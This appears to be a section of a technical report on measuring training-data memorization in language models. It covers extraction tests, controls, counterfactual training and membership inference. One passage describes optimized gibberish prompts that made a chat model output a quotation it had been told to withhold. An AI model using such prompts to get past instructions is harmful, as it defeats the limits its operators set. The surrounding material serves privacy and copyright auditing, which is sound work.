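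Computing R by listing the continuations is not feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants with one token replaced and more than a trillion with two. The model would have to score each one, and nearly all are nonsense, such as a sentence with "jazz" in place of "the". The tester can estimate R by sampling continuations and counting the near-copies, but this is slow when R is small. At R = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 samples to be fairly sure of seeing at least one near-copy, and about 100,000 to estimate R with a standard error of 10%.

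Cooper and colleagues' alternative, decoding-constrained beam search, looks only for probable continuations. Beam search is an established way of generating text that follows several partial continuations at once. Their version keeps 20 and works as follows:

1. Extend each partial continuation by each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
2. Compute each candidate's probability under top-40 sampling.
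3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat, except at the last token, where all 800 remain.
4. Count the edits between each finished continuation and the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

The sum is a lower bound on R because each probability is exact, no continuation is counted twice, and the search may have dropped other near-copies. For a prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each, the model processes 1,030 tokens during the search, the same as for 20 random samples and about ten times as many as for one greedy output. If R were 0.01, 20 random samples would have an 82% chance of containing no near-copy.

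The search works well on memorized text because such text stays near the top of the model's ranking almost throughout. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because ten would bring the product down to 0.5¹⁰, which is about 0.00098, or less. The other 41 or more tokens each have a probability above 0.5, so each is the model's top-ranked token at that step. Such a continuation is unlikely to drop out of the best 20. It cannot drop out if its running probability stays above 1/21 at every step, because 20 other continuations at least as probable would push the total above 1.

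For the *Gatsby* sentence, the search showed that the model produces the suffix, give or take a few tokens, with probability at least 0.716, five times the probability of the exact suffix. With only one edit allowed, the lower bound was 0.468. An auditor who took one sample and looked for an exact match would find none 86% of the time.

### How much the exact test misses

Cooper and colleagues obtained the two rates given earlier for OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% and 2.57%, in a wider comparison of methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data. In each test, they gave the model 50 tokens and compared its output with the next 50. In the probabilistic tests, they counted a passage as extracted if its extraction probability was at least 0.001. The threshold needed depends on how the model scores comparable text outside its training data, which the next section covers.

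| Test | Exact match required | Up to five token edits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The greedy exact test, the most common one, found 61 passages, while the most tolerant test found 257, more than four times as many. The probabilistic figures are lower bounds because they come from beam search, which can miss passages. Scoring the exact suffixes directly in one pass found 19 more and raised the exact probabilistic rate from 1.42% to 1.61%. Even the most tolerant test extracted fewer than 3% of the passages, so none of these tests found a copy for most of the sample.

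The exact test missed more on *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers cut the novel into 13,390 passages of 100 tokens and ran the test on Llama 2 70B. They could extract 4,324 passages, but 1,606 of those qualified only when they allowed edits. For 1,289 of the 1,606 (80.3%), the probability of an exact match under top-40 sampling was zero. Across all 1,606, the total probability of the near-copies averaged 0.086.

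Many of the differences were trivial. In one passage, the model added a space after a dash, writing "money— that" where the reference copy had "money—that". The near-copies of this passage had a total probability of 0.777. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, some of the "errors" may be exact copies of an edition that the auditor does not have.

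The passages start 20 characters apart and overlap heavily, so one unusual dash can make the exact test fail on around ten of them in a row. The figure of 1,606 is therefore not a count of separate memorized passages. Overlap does not explain the effect of model size, though, because the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, was tested on the same passages and had only 76 that needed the tolerant test.

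Testers cannot correct for the undercount by multiplying the exact rate by a fixed factor. On *Gatsby*, the exact wording made up a smaller share of the near-verbatim risk in larger Llama 2 models. But on the Enron emails that the researchers could extract, its median share rose from 4.69% in Pythia 1B to 61.94% in Pythia 12B.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

The more sensitive tests need access that outsiders often lack. One-pass scoring requires the probability of every token in the suffix, and the beam search also requires the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Anyone with the model's weights can get both. An auditor of a commercial chatbot that returns only text has to sample and pay for the hundreds or thousands of attempts in the table above, and filters may hide any that succeed.

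A tester also needs the text and must prompt with the right part of it. All the rates above come from prompts taken from the text itself. Hayes and colleagues modelled an ordinary user with limited information and left stronger attackers to other work. Short records are also harder to test. The harbour master's note is eleven words long, which is too short for a 50-token prefix, let alone a suffix. The tester could use a four-word suffix, but then a tolerance of five words would be meaningless, because any four words can be turned into any other four with at most four substitutions.

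Some memorized text is also too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a passage from a book, because comparable passages it had never seen had even lower probabilities. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 3 × 10²⁷ samples to have a good chance of seeing such a passage. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable" for memorized text that the model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts, and they warn that failing to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data.

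Allowing edits can also hide differences that matter. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the opening of a Wikipedia article on a Japanese handball player who competed at the 1988 Olympics. The greedy output followed the article closely but put him at the 1984 Games. A tolerance of five tokens would count this as a near-copy, which is reasonable if the concern is copied prose, but not if it is a private date or telephone number, since the model would have given the wrong one. The exact text, with the right year, had a probability of 9.09%, so the tester should also report the exact probability for facts like these.

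No practical tolerance catches a paraphrase. The synthetic note that begins "Dismissed as a harbour master last spring" reveals the patient's story, but almost every word differs from the original. A tolerance wide enough to cover it would also cover notes about other people. The tester could instead run the beam search and compare the continuations with the original by meaning, which Cooper and colleagues mention as a possibility in their near-verbatim study. But a model can express the same fact in many ways, each with a small probability, so a search that keeps only the 20 most probable continuations would probably miss most of them.

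## Setting a baseline with text the model never saw

On an extraction test, predictable text that the model never saw can score high, and memorized text can score low enough to look like a failed extraction. A tester can interpret a score by running the same test on matched controls, which are texts chosen to resemble the one being tested but absent from the training data. Privacy checks on synthetic data use held-out records for the same purpose.

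### Tests that succeed on unseen text

The simplest misleading test of memorization is a prompt that contains the answer. In Cooper's example, a user gives a chatbot the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel and asks the chatbot to repeat it. A capable chatbot will do so whether or not it trained on the book.

Cooper and colleagues measured this effect in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 3,000 from later entries. It exactly reproduced 70.1% of the passages from the training data and 70.6% of the later ones. A tester who used only passages from the training data might have mistaken the 70% for extraction.

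The researchers who first extracted training data from a large language model, in 2021, knew about such prompts and avoided them by keeping their own short. But even a short prompt can contain a repeating pattern. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B readily kept repeating the phrase "green pizza telescope".

A more serious test can fail in the same way. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted a test that developers could not defeat by instructing a model to withhold memorized text. They reasoned that if a short prompt can make a model produce a longer text, the weights must supply the rest of the information. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio:

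ACR = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly

They count a text as memorized if the ratio exceeds 1. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so they use a search algorithm that starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the text more probable. When a prompt produces the text, the algorithm tries one token fewer, and when the search stalls, it tries five more. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish, but they can extract text that ordinary prompts can't. For example, a Llama 2 chat model that was told not to give famous quotations refused a plain request for one, but a few optimized tokens still made it produce the quotation.

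Schwarzschild and colleagues ran controls on 100 strings of random tokens and on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. They never found a prompt shorter than the text, and concluded that the method was robust against false positives. But Cooper and colleagues object that the controls used only the Pythia models, although the main results came from other models, and that neither kind of text was a good match for famous quotations.

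Cooper and colleagues then tried a closer match on Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. For a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended, they found a 22-token prompt. That ratio is 1.05, so the remark would count as memorized.

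This is one counterexample from a modified test. In 11 of 16 runs, the original code reported success for prompts that did not make the model produce the text under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues therefore accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities was at least 0.9. For 23 tokens, this guarantees only about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of producing the complete remark. The prompt also contained several of the remark's words, which the definition of the ratio allows. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but a ratio slightly above 1 is poor evidence of it if unseen text can score nearly as high.

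### Turning controls into a threshold

Researchers have often run extraction tests on unseen text as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a conformal test, which judges a new case by its rank among known ones:

1. Before looking at any scores, fix the model, prompts, decoding settings and scoring method, and choose a target false-positive rate α.
2. Draw N controls by the same rule as the candidates (the texts under test). They should have the same source, format and length, but must be non-members.
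3. Score the controls and the candidates in the same way.
4. For each candidate s, compute the p-value

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

5. If p(s) is at most α, claim that the model has memorized s. Otherwise, make no claim.

The last two steps amount to setting a threshold at the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. A candidate must score strictly above this threshold.

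Suppose the clinic from the earlier example draws 19 notes written after it trained its model. It scores each note by the probability that the model produces the second half when given the first. The three highest scores are 0.020, 0.008 and 0.003, and the other 16 are below 0.001. The clinic then scores three notes from the training data.

| Note | Score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Result at α = 5% | Result at α = 10% |
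|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Memorized | Memorized |
| B | 0.010 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | No claim | Memorized |
| C | 0.002 | 3 | 4/20 = 20% | No claim | No claim |

At α = 5%, K is 1 and the threshold is 0.020. At α = 10%, K is 2 and the threshold falls to 0.008. At α = 1%, K rounds down to 0 and no note can pass, even one the model completes every time. The clinic would need at least 99 controls to make a claim at the 1% level.

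The test relies on an assumption called exchangeability. If note A were another unseen note, drawn in the same way as the controls, each of the 20 notes would be equally likely to have the highest score, so A would come first only one time in 20. This is true however the scores are distributed. The test also needs no special rule for "repeat after me" prompts, because the controls score as high as the candidates and nothing clears the threshold.

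The 5% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the clinic might have drawn. A set with no high scorers would make the threshold too low. If the clinic draws its controls independently, the chance that none of the 19 is among the highest-scoring 15% of unseen notes is 0.85¹⁹, or about 5%. The clinic can therefore be about 95% confident only that its true false-positive rate is below 15%. With 5,000 controls and a target rate of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate a corresponding limit of 0.18%.

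The guarantee also applies to only one text at a time. A tester who checks 5,000 unseen texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. With 5,000 controls and the simplest correction for multiple tests, she could test only 250 texts while keeping the chance of any false claim below 5%.

### How controls go wrong

If some of the controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high and the test will miss memorized text. The threshold will be too low if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to training, and the test will then flag text the model has not memorized.

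Quotations cause the first error. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 Hunger Games novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama 3.1 almost certainly saw in training. A model may complete a quoted passage with near certainty, and if that passage stays among the controls, hardly any other passage can score above it.

Near-duplicates have the same effect, because a control that differs from a training text by only a word or two is not really unseen. Cooper and colleagues raise this objection to experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which retrained models completed text that n-gram filters had deleted from the training data. Cooper and colleagues count a text as a member of the training data if near-duplicates of it remain there, so they treat its completion as evidence of memorization. Liu and colleagues also found near-duplicates, so the dispute is largely about how to define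 membership.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already reported this problem in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, finding that attacks often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They describe an auditor who uses an attack in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could discredit the auditor by showing how often the attack flags similar records that the company never used.

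Changes over time cause the second error. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that articles published after a model's training cutoff may mention later events or cover different topics. A model may therefore give them lower scores than older articles even if it trained on neither. A tester can reduce the difference by choosing candidates from just before the cutoff and controls from just after it. But the developer may have collected the website a year earlier, in which case the model trained on none of the candidates. Published cutoff dates can also be wrong, and the texts a model is most likely to memorize tend to be older, with many copies online.

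An author might instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but other people write about a text once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still give the version with the real name a higher score, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages that mention Harry Potter.

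Zhang and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that controls do not measure the false-positive rate that matters in an accusation, which is how often models trained without this text would give it such a high score. Controls show how one model scores other texts, and that model might give this text an unusual score by chance. The researchers argue that ranking the text among alternatives solves the problem only if someone chose it at random from those alternatives and the choice did not affect the rest of the training data. A tester can approximate random choice by sampling candidates and controls from the same kind of source, but this does not help an author who wants to test one particular novel.

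A publisher who plans ahead can set a baseline with canaries, which are meaningless strings planted in published text. Suppose she picks one of 1,000 such strings at random and hides it in the code of a web page. If the model never trained on that string, the string has only a 1% chance of being among the ten to which the model assigns the highest probability. This method is sound, but it can't test text that was already published without a canary.

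### How a baseline changes the Wikipedia results

Cooper and colleagues applied the conformal test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, without chat training. They drew 5,000 members from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the actual next 10 or 50 tokens.

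| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

A greedy output either matches or doesn't, so the tester has no threshold to adjust and can't lower the false-positive rate below the p-value of a match. With the 10-token suffix, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, which gives a p-value of (1 + 91)/5,001, or 1.84%. That is about 24% of the rate for members, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction, though the tester can't tell from this comparison which matches those are.

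With the 50-token suffix, the model reproduced only one control, and that one contained text from before the cutoff. Coincidence therefore explains almost none of the long matches, which supports the 50-token minimum that Cooper calls the field standard. These results differ most from those for a one-token suffix, which the model got right for 65% of members and 58% of controls. Such short matches can easily be coincidental, which is also the problem behind the dispute over five-word matches in copyright audits.

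The lower half of the table uses exact probabilities under top-40 sampling. The calibrated memorization rate is the share of members above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. Short suffixes are so predictable that a member needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls, whereas a long suffix needs a probability of only about nine in a million. The 50-token test therefore finds more than twice as much memorization as the 10-token test, although its greedy match rate is a tenth as high.

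A passage just above the 50-token threshold would need roughly 340,000 samples for a 95% chance of appearing, but the controls show that even such a small probability per sample is unusual for unseen text.

These results depend heavily on a few controls. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, the strictest that 5,000 controls allow.

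### Memorized but not extractable

A copyright owner usually cares about one particular book, which can't be treated as a random draw from a population of books. Cooper and colleagues therefore score every passage of the book and compare the scores with those from another book by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003), which was in its training data, and used Brown's *The Secret of Secrets* (2025) as the control. They cut both novels into overlapping passages, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. To set a threshold, they removed quotations from the control, took the highest score among its remaining passages, and rounded it up to the next power of ten, which gave 10⁻²¹.

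Suffixes that score above this threshold cover 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code*. The figure is 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, each with its own control book. These percentages come without a false-positive rate because the overlapping passages are not independent samples and the threshold is only the highest score measured in one control book.

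The Harry Potter objection applies here too. People had been writing about *The Da Vinci Code* for two decades before Llama 3.1's training, so the model could have learned names and places from the novel without training on it. The control shares only some of the novel's characters. If other text made each of three names in a passage a hundred times more probable, the passage's score would rise by a factor of a million. The effect would be smaller where the prefix already contains the names. When Cooper and colleagues raise the threshold by a factor of 100,000, coverage of the novel is still 55.6%. Most of the result therefore holds even after a large correction for what the model could have learned from other text, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

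Most of this memorized text is too improbable to appear in an output. At a thousand attempts per second, a passage at the threshold would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of appearing. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorized only if it meets two conditions:

- its score clears the threshold set by matched controls
- a fixed procedure produces it within a stated number of attempts, with a stated high probability

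For example, to have a 95% chance of extracting a passage within 100,000 attempts, the model must produce it with a probability of at least 0.00003 per attempt. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim, and 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. An auditor who sampled 100,000 continuations of every passage and searched for exact copies would recover about an eighth of the novel, although there is evidence of memorization for about two-thirds of it.

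The second condition also allows methods other than sampling, if they take about as much computation. The beam search from the previous section recovers exact passages, covering 1.8% of the novel, that sampling would not produce in 100,000 attempts. Anyone who reports that a text is not extractable should therefore state the method as well as the number of attempts.

### Certifying that a text is absent

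Cooper and colleagues say that a score above the threshold supports a claim of memorization, but that a lower score is not evidence against it. For example, their fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, was also in Llama 3.1's training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold, and its scores looked much like the control's. An auditor without access to the training data might have concluded that Meta had left the book out.

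The conformal test limits the false-positive rate, f in the likelihood ratio given earlier, but it doesn't limit misses, so the catch rate c is still unknown. In the Wikipedia experiment, the 50-token test caught 2.74% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, a passage with a 50% chance of being a member still has a 49.3% chance if the test doesn't flag it. The catch rate for memorized text is probably higher, since the model will not have memorized every member, but measuring it would require knowing which members the model memorized.

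This makes it hard for an auditor to certify that a model has not memorized a text. The usual precautions protect developers from false accusations, but each also makes it easier for a model to pass. A stricter false-positive rate raises the threshold. Contaminated controls raise it too, which Cooper and colleagues call conservative because it leads to fewer claims of memorization. The same error helps a developer who wants to show that its model is safe. Leaving 12 contaminated controls in the Wikipedia test cut the measured rate to a seventh. To certify that a model has not memorized a text, an auditor would need to check the controls at least as carefully as when trying to show that it has.

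An auditor with access to token probabilities can certify that a given prompt is very unlikely to produce a passage, which is a narrower claim than that the model hasn't memorized it. If the passage has a probability of 10⁻¹² after that prompt, a billion attempts with the same settings have only about a 0.1% chance of producing it. This assurance is useful, but it covers only the prompts the auditor tried, and Schwarzschild and colleagues' search shows that a few strange tokens in a prompt can greatly change the output. Control texts can't show how often a test catches memorized text, because the model has memorized none of them.

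## Comparing models trained with and without the text

Matched controls compare one model's scores on different texts, so there is always some doubt about whether the controls were equally easy to predict. A counterfactual test keeps the text the same and changes the training data. If models predict a note much better after training on data that includes it than after training on similar data without it, including the note caused the improvement.

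### Measuring the effect of one text

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* defines a text's memorization score as the average performance of models trained with the text, minus the average for models trained without it. The researchers measured performance as the share of the text's tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the real tokens before them.

Suppose the clinic trains six models, each on a random half of its records, and scores two 50-token records. One contains the harbour master's story, and the other consists of stock phrases.

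| Model | Trained on harbour master's record? | Score on it | Trained on stock record? | Score on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.82 | Yes | 0.96 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.74 | No | 0.92 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.78 | No | 0.96 |
| 4 | No | 0.36 | Yes | 0.94 |
| 5 | No | 0.44 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 6 | No | 0.40 | No | 0.94 |

The harbour master's record averages 0.78 when it is in the training data and 0.40 when it is not, so its memorization score is 0.38. The stock record averages 0.96 and 0.94, so its score is 0.02. Including a record in the training data therefore makes a large difference only to how well the models predict the harbour master's record, even though every model predicts the stock record better and an overlap check on the clinic's output would probably flag the stock record's phrases first.

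Six models are too few for a reliable estimate. The harbour master's score would be 0.30 if we compared only models 2 and 5, and 0.46 if we compared only models 1 and 4. The researchers trained 400 models on each of three collections of about two million documents. Each model was trained on a quarter of the documents in its collection, so about 100 models had trained on any given document. In the news collection, a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, while a template notice about stock options scored 0.04.

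This comes closer than string matching to what people usually want to know, which is whether the model would behave differently if the text had been left out. The test can also measure the effect of one text on another. The influence of a training text x on a text x′ is

infl(x ⇒ x′) = average of M(f, x′) over models trained with x − average of M(f, x′) over models trained without x

The clinic could compare models trained with and without the harbour master's note to test whether the note made the synthetic sentence "Dismissed as a harbour master last spring" easier to predict, even though the two share no 3-gram. In the experiments, however, influence mostly followed shared wording. One news article had an influence of 0.378 on an identical copy at another web address, a second had an influence of 0.121 on a nearly identical report, and a third had an influence of only 0.036 on a differently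 worded report of the same turkey recall. The researchers suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between texts with the same meaning and no common wording, but they did not test this.

The score can be low even for text that a model reproduces perfectly, such as a poem that appears a thousand times in the training data. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in the collection, scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A publisher who wants to know whether a model has memorized a popular book therefore needs to compare models trained on all copies of the book with models trained on none.

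The method also takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used models of only about 112 million parameters. They trained each for 60 passes over its data, far more than is usual for large models, and memorization grew with the number of passes. Because the score is an average over many models, it describes a training procedure rather than any particular released model.

### Canaries, reference models and likelihood ratios

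Developers cannot retrain a large model hundreds of times, but they can plant canaries in their own training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) gave each canary a 50% chance of being included in the data they used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, and repeated each included canary several times. The excluded canaries are ideal controls because they differ from the included ones only by chance. A single training run can test many canaries.

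However, the result directly measures only how well the model memorized the canaries. To approximate the worst case, testers usually make canaries from rare and surprising text, which models memorize more readily than ordinary prose. Meeus and colleagues describe such an audit as a lower bound on the risk. Detecting a canary proves that training left traces, but real records may have left traces even when testers fail to detect a canary, since some of those records may occur more often in the data.

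Researchers who cannot train a large model themselves can use publicly released pairs of models. *Hubble* (2025) provides eight core models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Half were trained on data with inserted texts that imitate copyrighted passages, private details and benchmark questions, and the other half on data without them.

To test an ordinary text in an existing model, the tester can train reference models on similar data and compare probabilities. Meeus and colleagues use the score

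ratio(x) = P(x) under the target model / average of P(x) over the reference models

Suppose the clinic's model gives a stock sentence a probability of 0.02 and the harbour master's note a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁹. Three reference models that never trained on the note give the stock sentence an average probability of 0.019. They give the note 1 × 10⁻¹¹, 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹, an average of 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The ratio of the clinic's model's probability to the reference average is 1.05 for the stock sentence and 300 for the note. The clinic's model is over three million times as likely to write the stock sentence as the note, but only the note is much more likely under the clinic's model than under the reference models.

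The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, also allows for how much scores vary between models. The tester trains some reference models with x and some without it, then records each model's loss on x, a measure of prediction error. She fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and computes

Λ(x) = height of the "with" curve at the target model's loss / height of the "without" curve at the same loss

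For example, the losses might centre on 2.0 for models trained with the note and 2.4 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, it lies 0.1 from the first centre and 0.3 from the second, so

Λ = exp(−0.1² / (2 × 0.2²)) / exp(−0.3² / (2 × 0.2²)) = e⁻⁰·¹²⁵ / e⁻¹·¹²⁵ = e ≈ 2.7

The odds that the note was in the training data rise by a factor of 2.7, which turns a 50% chance into 73%. A loss of 2.2, halfway between the centres, would give a ratio of 1, which would be no evidence either way.

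### Deleting the matches and retraining

Liu and colleagues ran a counterfactual test of n-gram membership by deleting text from the training data and retraining the model. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, completed 151,598 sequences from this data. After they deleted exact copies of these sequences, the retrained model still completed roughly 60,000 of the sequences. When they instead deleted every stretch of text that shared a five-token run with one of the sequences, the retrained model completed roughly 1,500.

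These results partly support overlap checks, since deleting exact copies stopped about 60% of the completions. For the other 40%, a search of the filtered data for the 50-token sequence would have found nothing, yet the model still produced it.

The researchers then picked some of these surviving sequences at random, searched the original training data for passages within 20 edits, and found near-duplicates for every one. Repeated boilerplate may be a common source of these near-duplicates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same exact-deletion test on a 1-billion-parameter model, and many of the memorized texts were software licences and other standard wording. That study also reduced the amount of retraining needed by combining several experiments in one training run.

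Cooper and colleagues object that such texts were still members of the training data. Their objection is a good defence of extraction as evidence of memorization, but it makes the n-gram check look worse. If near-duplicates count as members, the filter left members in the data and the overlap search failed to detect them.

The objection is less convincing for the fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles. They then fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 2,000 distorted versions of a text. They tried three distortions, with varying success:

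- embedding short, overlapping pieces of the text in random tokens
- replacing tokens at intervals too close together to leave any n-gram intact
- switching letters at random between capitals and lower case

When the embedded pieces are short, most of each example is random, so no single example is a near-duplicate of the target. The text can be recovered only by combining many examples, so a check that compares two texts at a time will miss it, whether it counts n-grams or edits.

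### How much altered copies add

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorization of the original. They wrote 100-token canaries and selected each one or left it out by a coin flip. They added each selected canary and several altered copies of it to a dataset, then continued training an existing model on that data. They used AUC to measure how well a membership inference attack could tell the selected canaries from the others. They then repeated the training with exact copies only, to find how many would produce the same AUC. They divided that number by the number of altered copies to get the value of one altered copy as a fraction of an exact one.

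| Change to the 100-token canary | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 1 random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the other rows come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. The copies in the last row share no two consecutive tokens with the canary, except by coincidence. An overlap check would score them zero, yet five of them add about as much memorization as one exact copy. The training data always included the original canary as well, which a search would have found. The experiment therefore shows how much the undetected copies add to memorization of the canary, but not whether they would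 be enough to cause it on their own.

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books, each with a 100-token string hidden in it. With one copy of the string per book, the attack had an AUC of 0.59, and with ten exact copies it had 0.90. Replacing four tokens in the repeated copies lowered the AUC only to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. Four evenly spaced replacements also hid the copies from software that removes duplicates of 50 tokens or more.

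Altered copies are common in real training data. The 2026 study examined SlimPajama, a large public corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. It found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more copies that differed by up to 10 edits, and over 20,000 that differed by up to 50 edits.

The same study found that paraphrases contributed to memorization mainly through the words they kept, which is somewhat reassuring. Swapping tokens for plausible alternatives preserved only slightly more memorization than swapping them for random ones. However, the attack scored the canary's exact wording, so it did not test whether a model can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another, as in the harbour master's case.

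### Limits of membership inference

Membership inference attacks need the same scrutiny as overlap checks. Early attacks on large language models worked without reference models. Some used only the model's loss on a text, and others compared that loss with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. Several studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they compared texts from before and after the model's training cutoff, which a program could tell apart by recent names and dates without using the model. In controlled comparisons, such as those in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the attacks often did little better than guessing.

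Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated whether the attacks were too weak or the task was too hard. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web documents, so members and non-members did not differ in date or topic. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. For models trained on their data once, as is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. In a separate test, doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

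Training on the same data more than once made the attack more successful. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over a dataset half the size. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on a small set of notes for several passes may therefore expose its records more than these one-pass results suggest.

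Of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the collection were members, so these figures imply a likelihood ratio of 713/287, or about 2.5. If only 1% of the texts had been in the training data, being in the top group would raise a text's chance of being a member to just 2.4%. LiRA's classification of an individual text could also change when the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order.

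Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 members. The easiest to extract had about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing per attempt, so a tester would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it. They found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily the model reproduced it. A tester therefore can't use a failed extraction to dismiss a membership result, or a failed membership attack to dismiss the risk of extraction.

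A failed attack is also weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Texts used early in training were harder to detect than those used late, probably because later training had partly overwritten their effect. If a well-calibrated attack finds nothing unusual about the loss on a text, that is still some evidence that the model has not memorized its wording.

### An upper bound from differential privacy

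An attack can show only that a model leaks at least a certain amount, because a better attack might find more. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A developer has to build it into training, usually by capping how far one record can move the weights at each step and adding random noise.

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which are identical except for one record. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible trained models,

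P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

δ is a small allowance for cases that break the main limit, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records. If δ is zero, nothing anyone learns from the model can change the odds that a record was in the training data by more than a factor of e^ε. LiRA estimates this kind of ratio for one record and one model, while differential privacy caps it for all records and models.

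The limit also applies to the fraction of members that any membership test can correctly identify. When δ = 0, a test with false-positive rate f can identify at most a fraction e^ε × f of members.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest possible chance of membership, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
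| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

For ε = 8, multiplying by e^ε would give a catch rate far above 100%, so the table uses the same definition's limit on misses instead. At this level, the guarantee allows almost complete exposure of a record. The noise may protect records much better than the proof guarantees, but the developer would need other evidence to show that.

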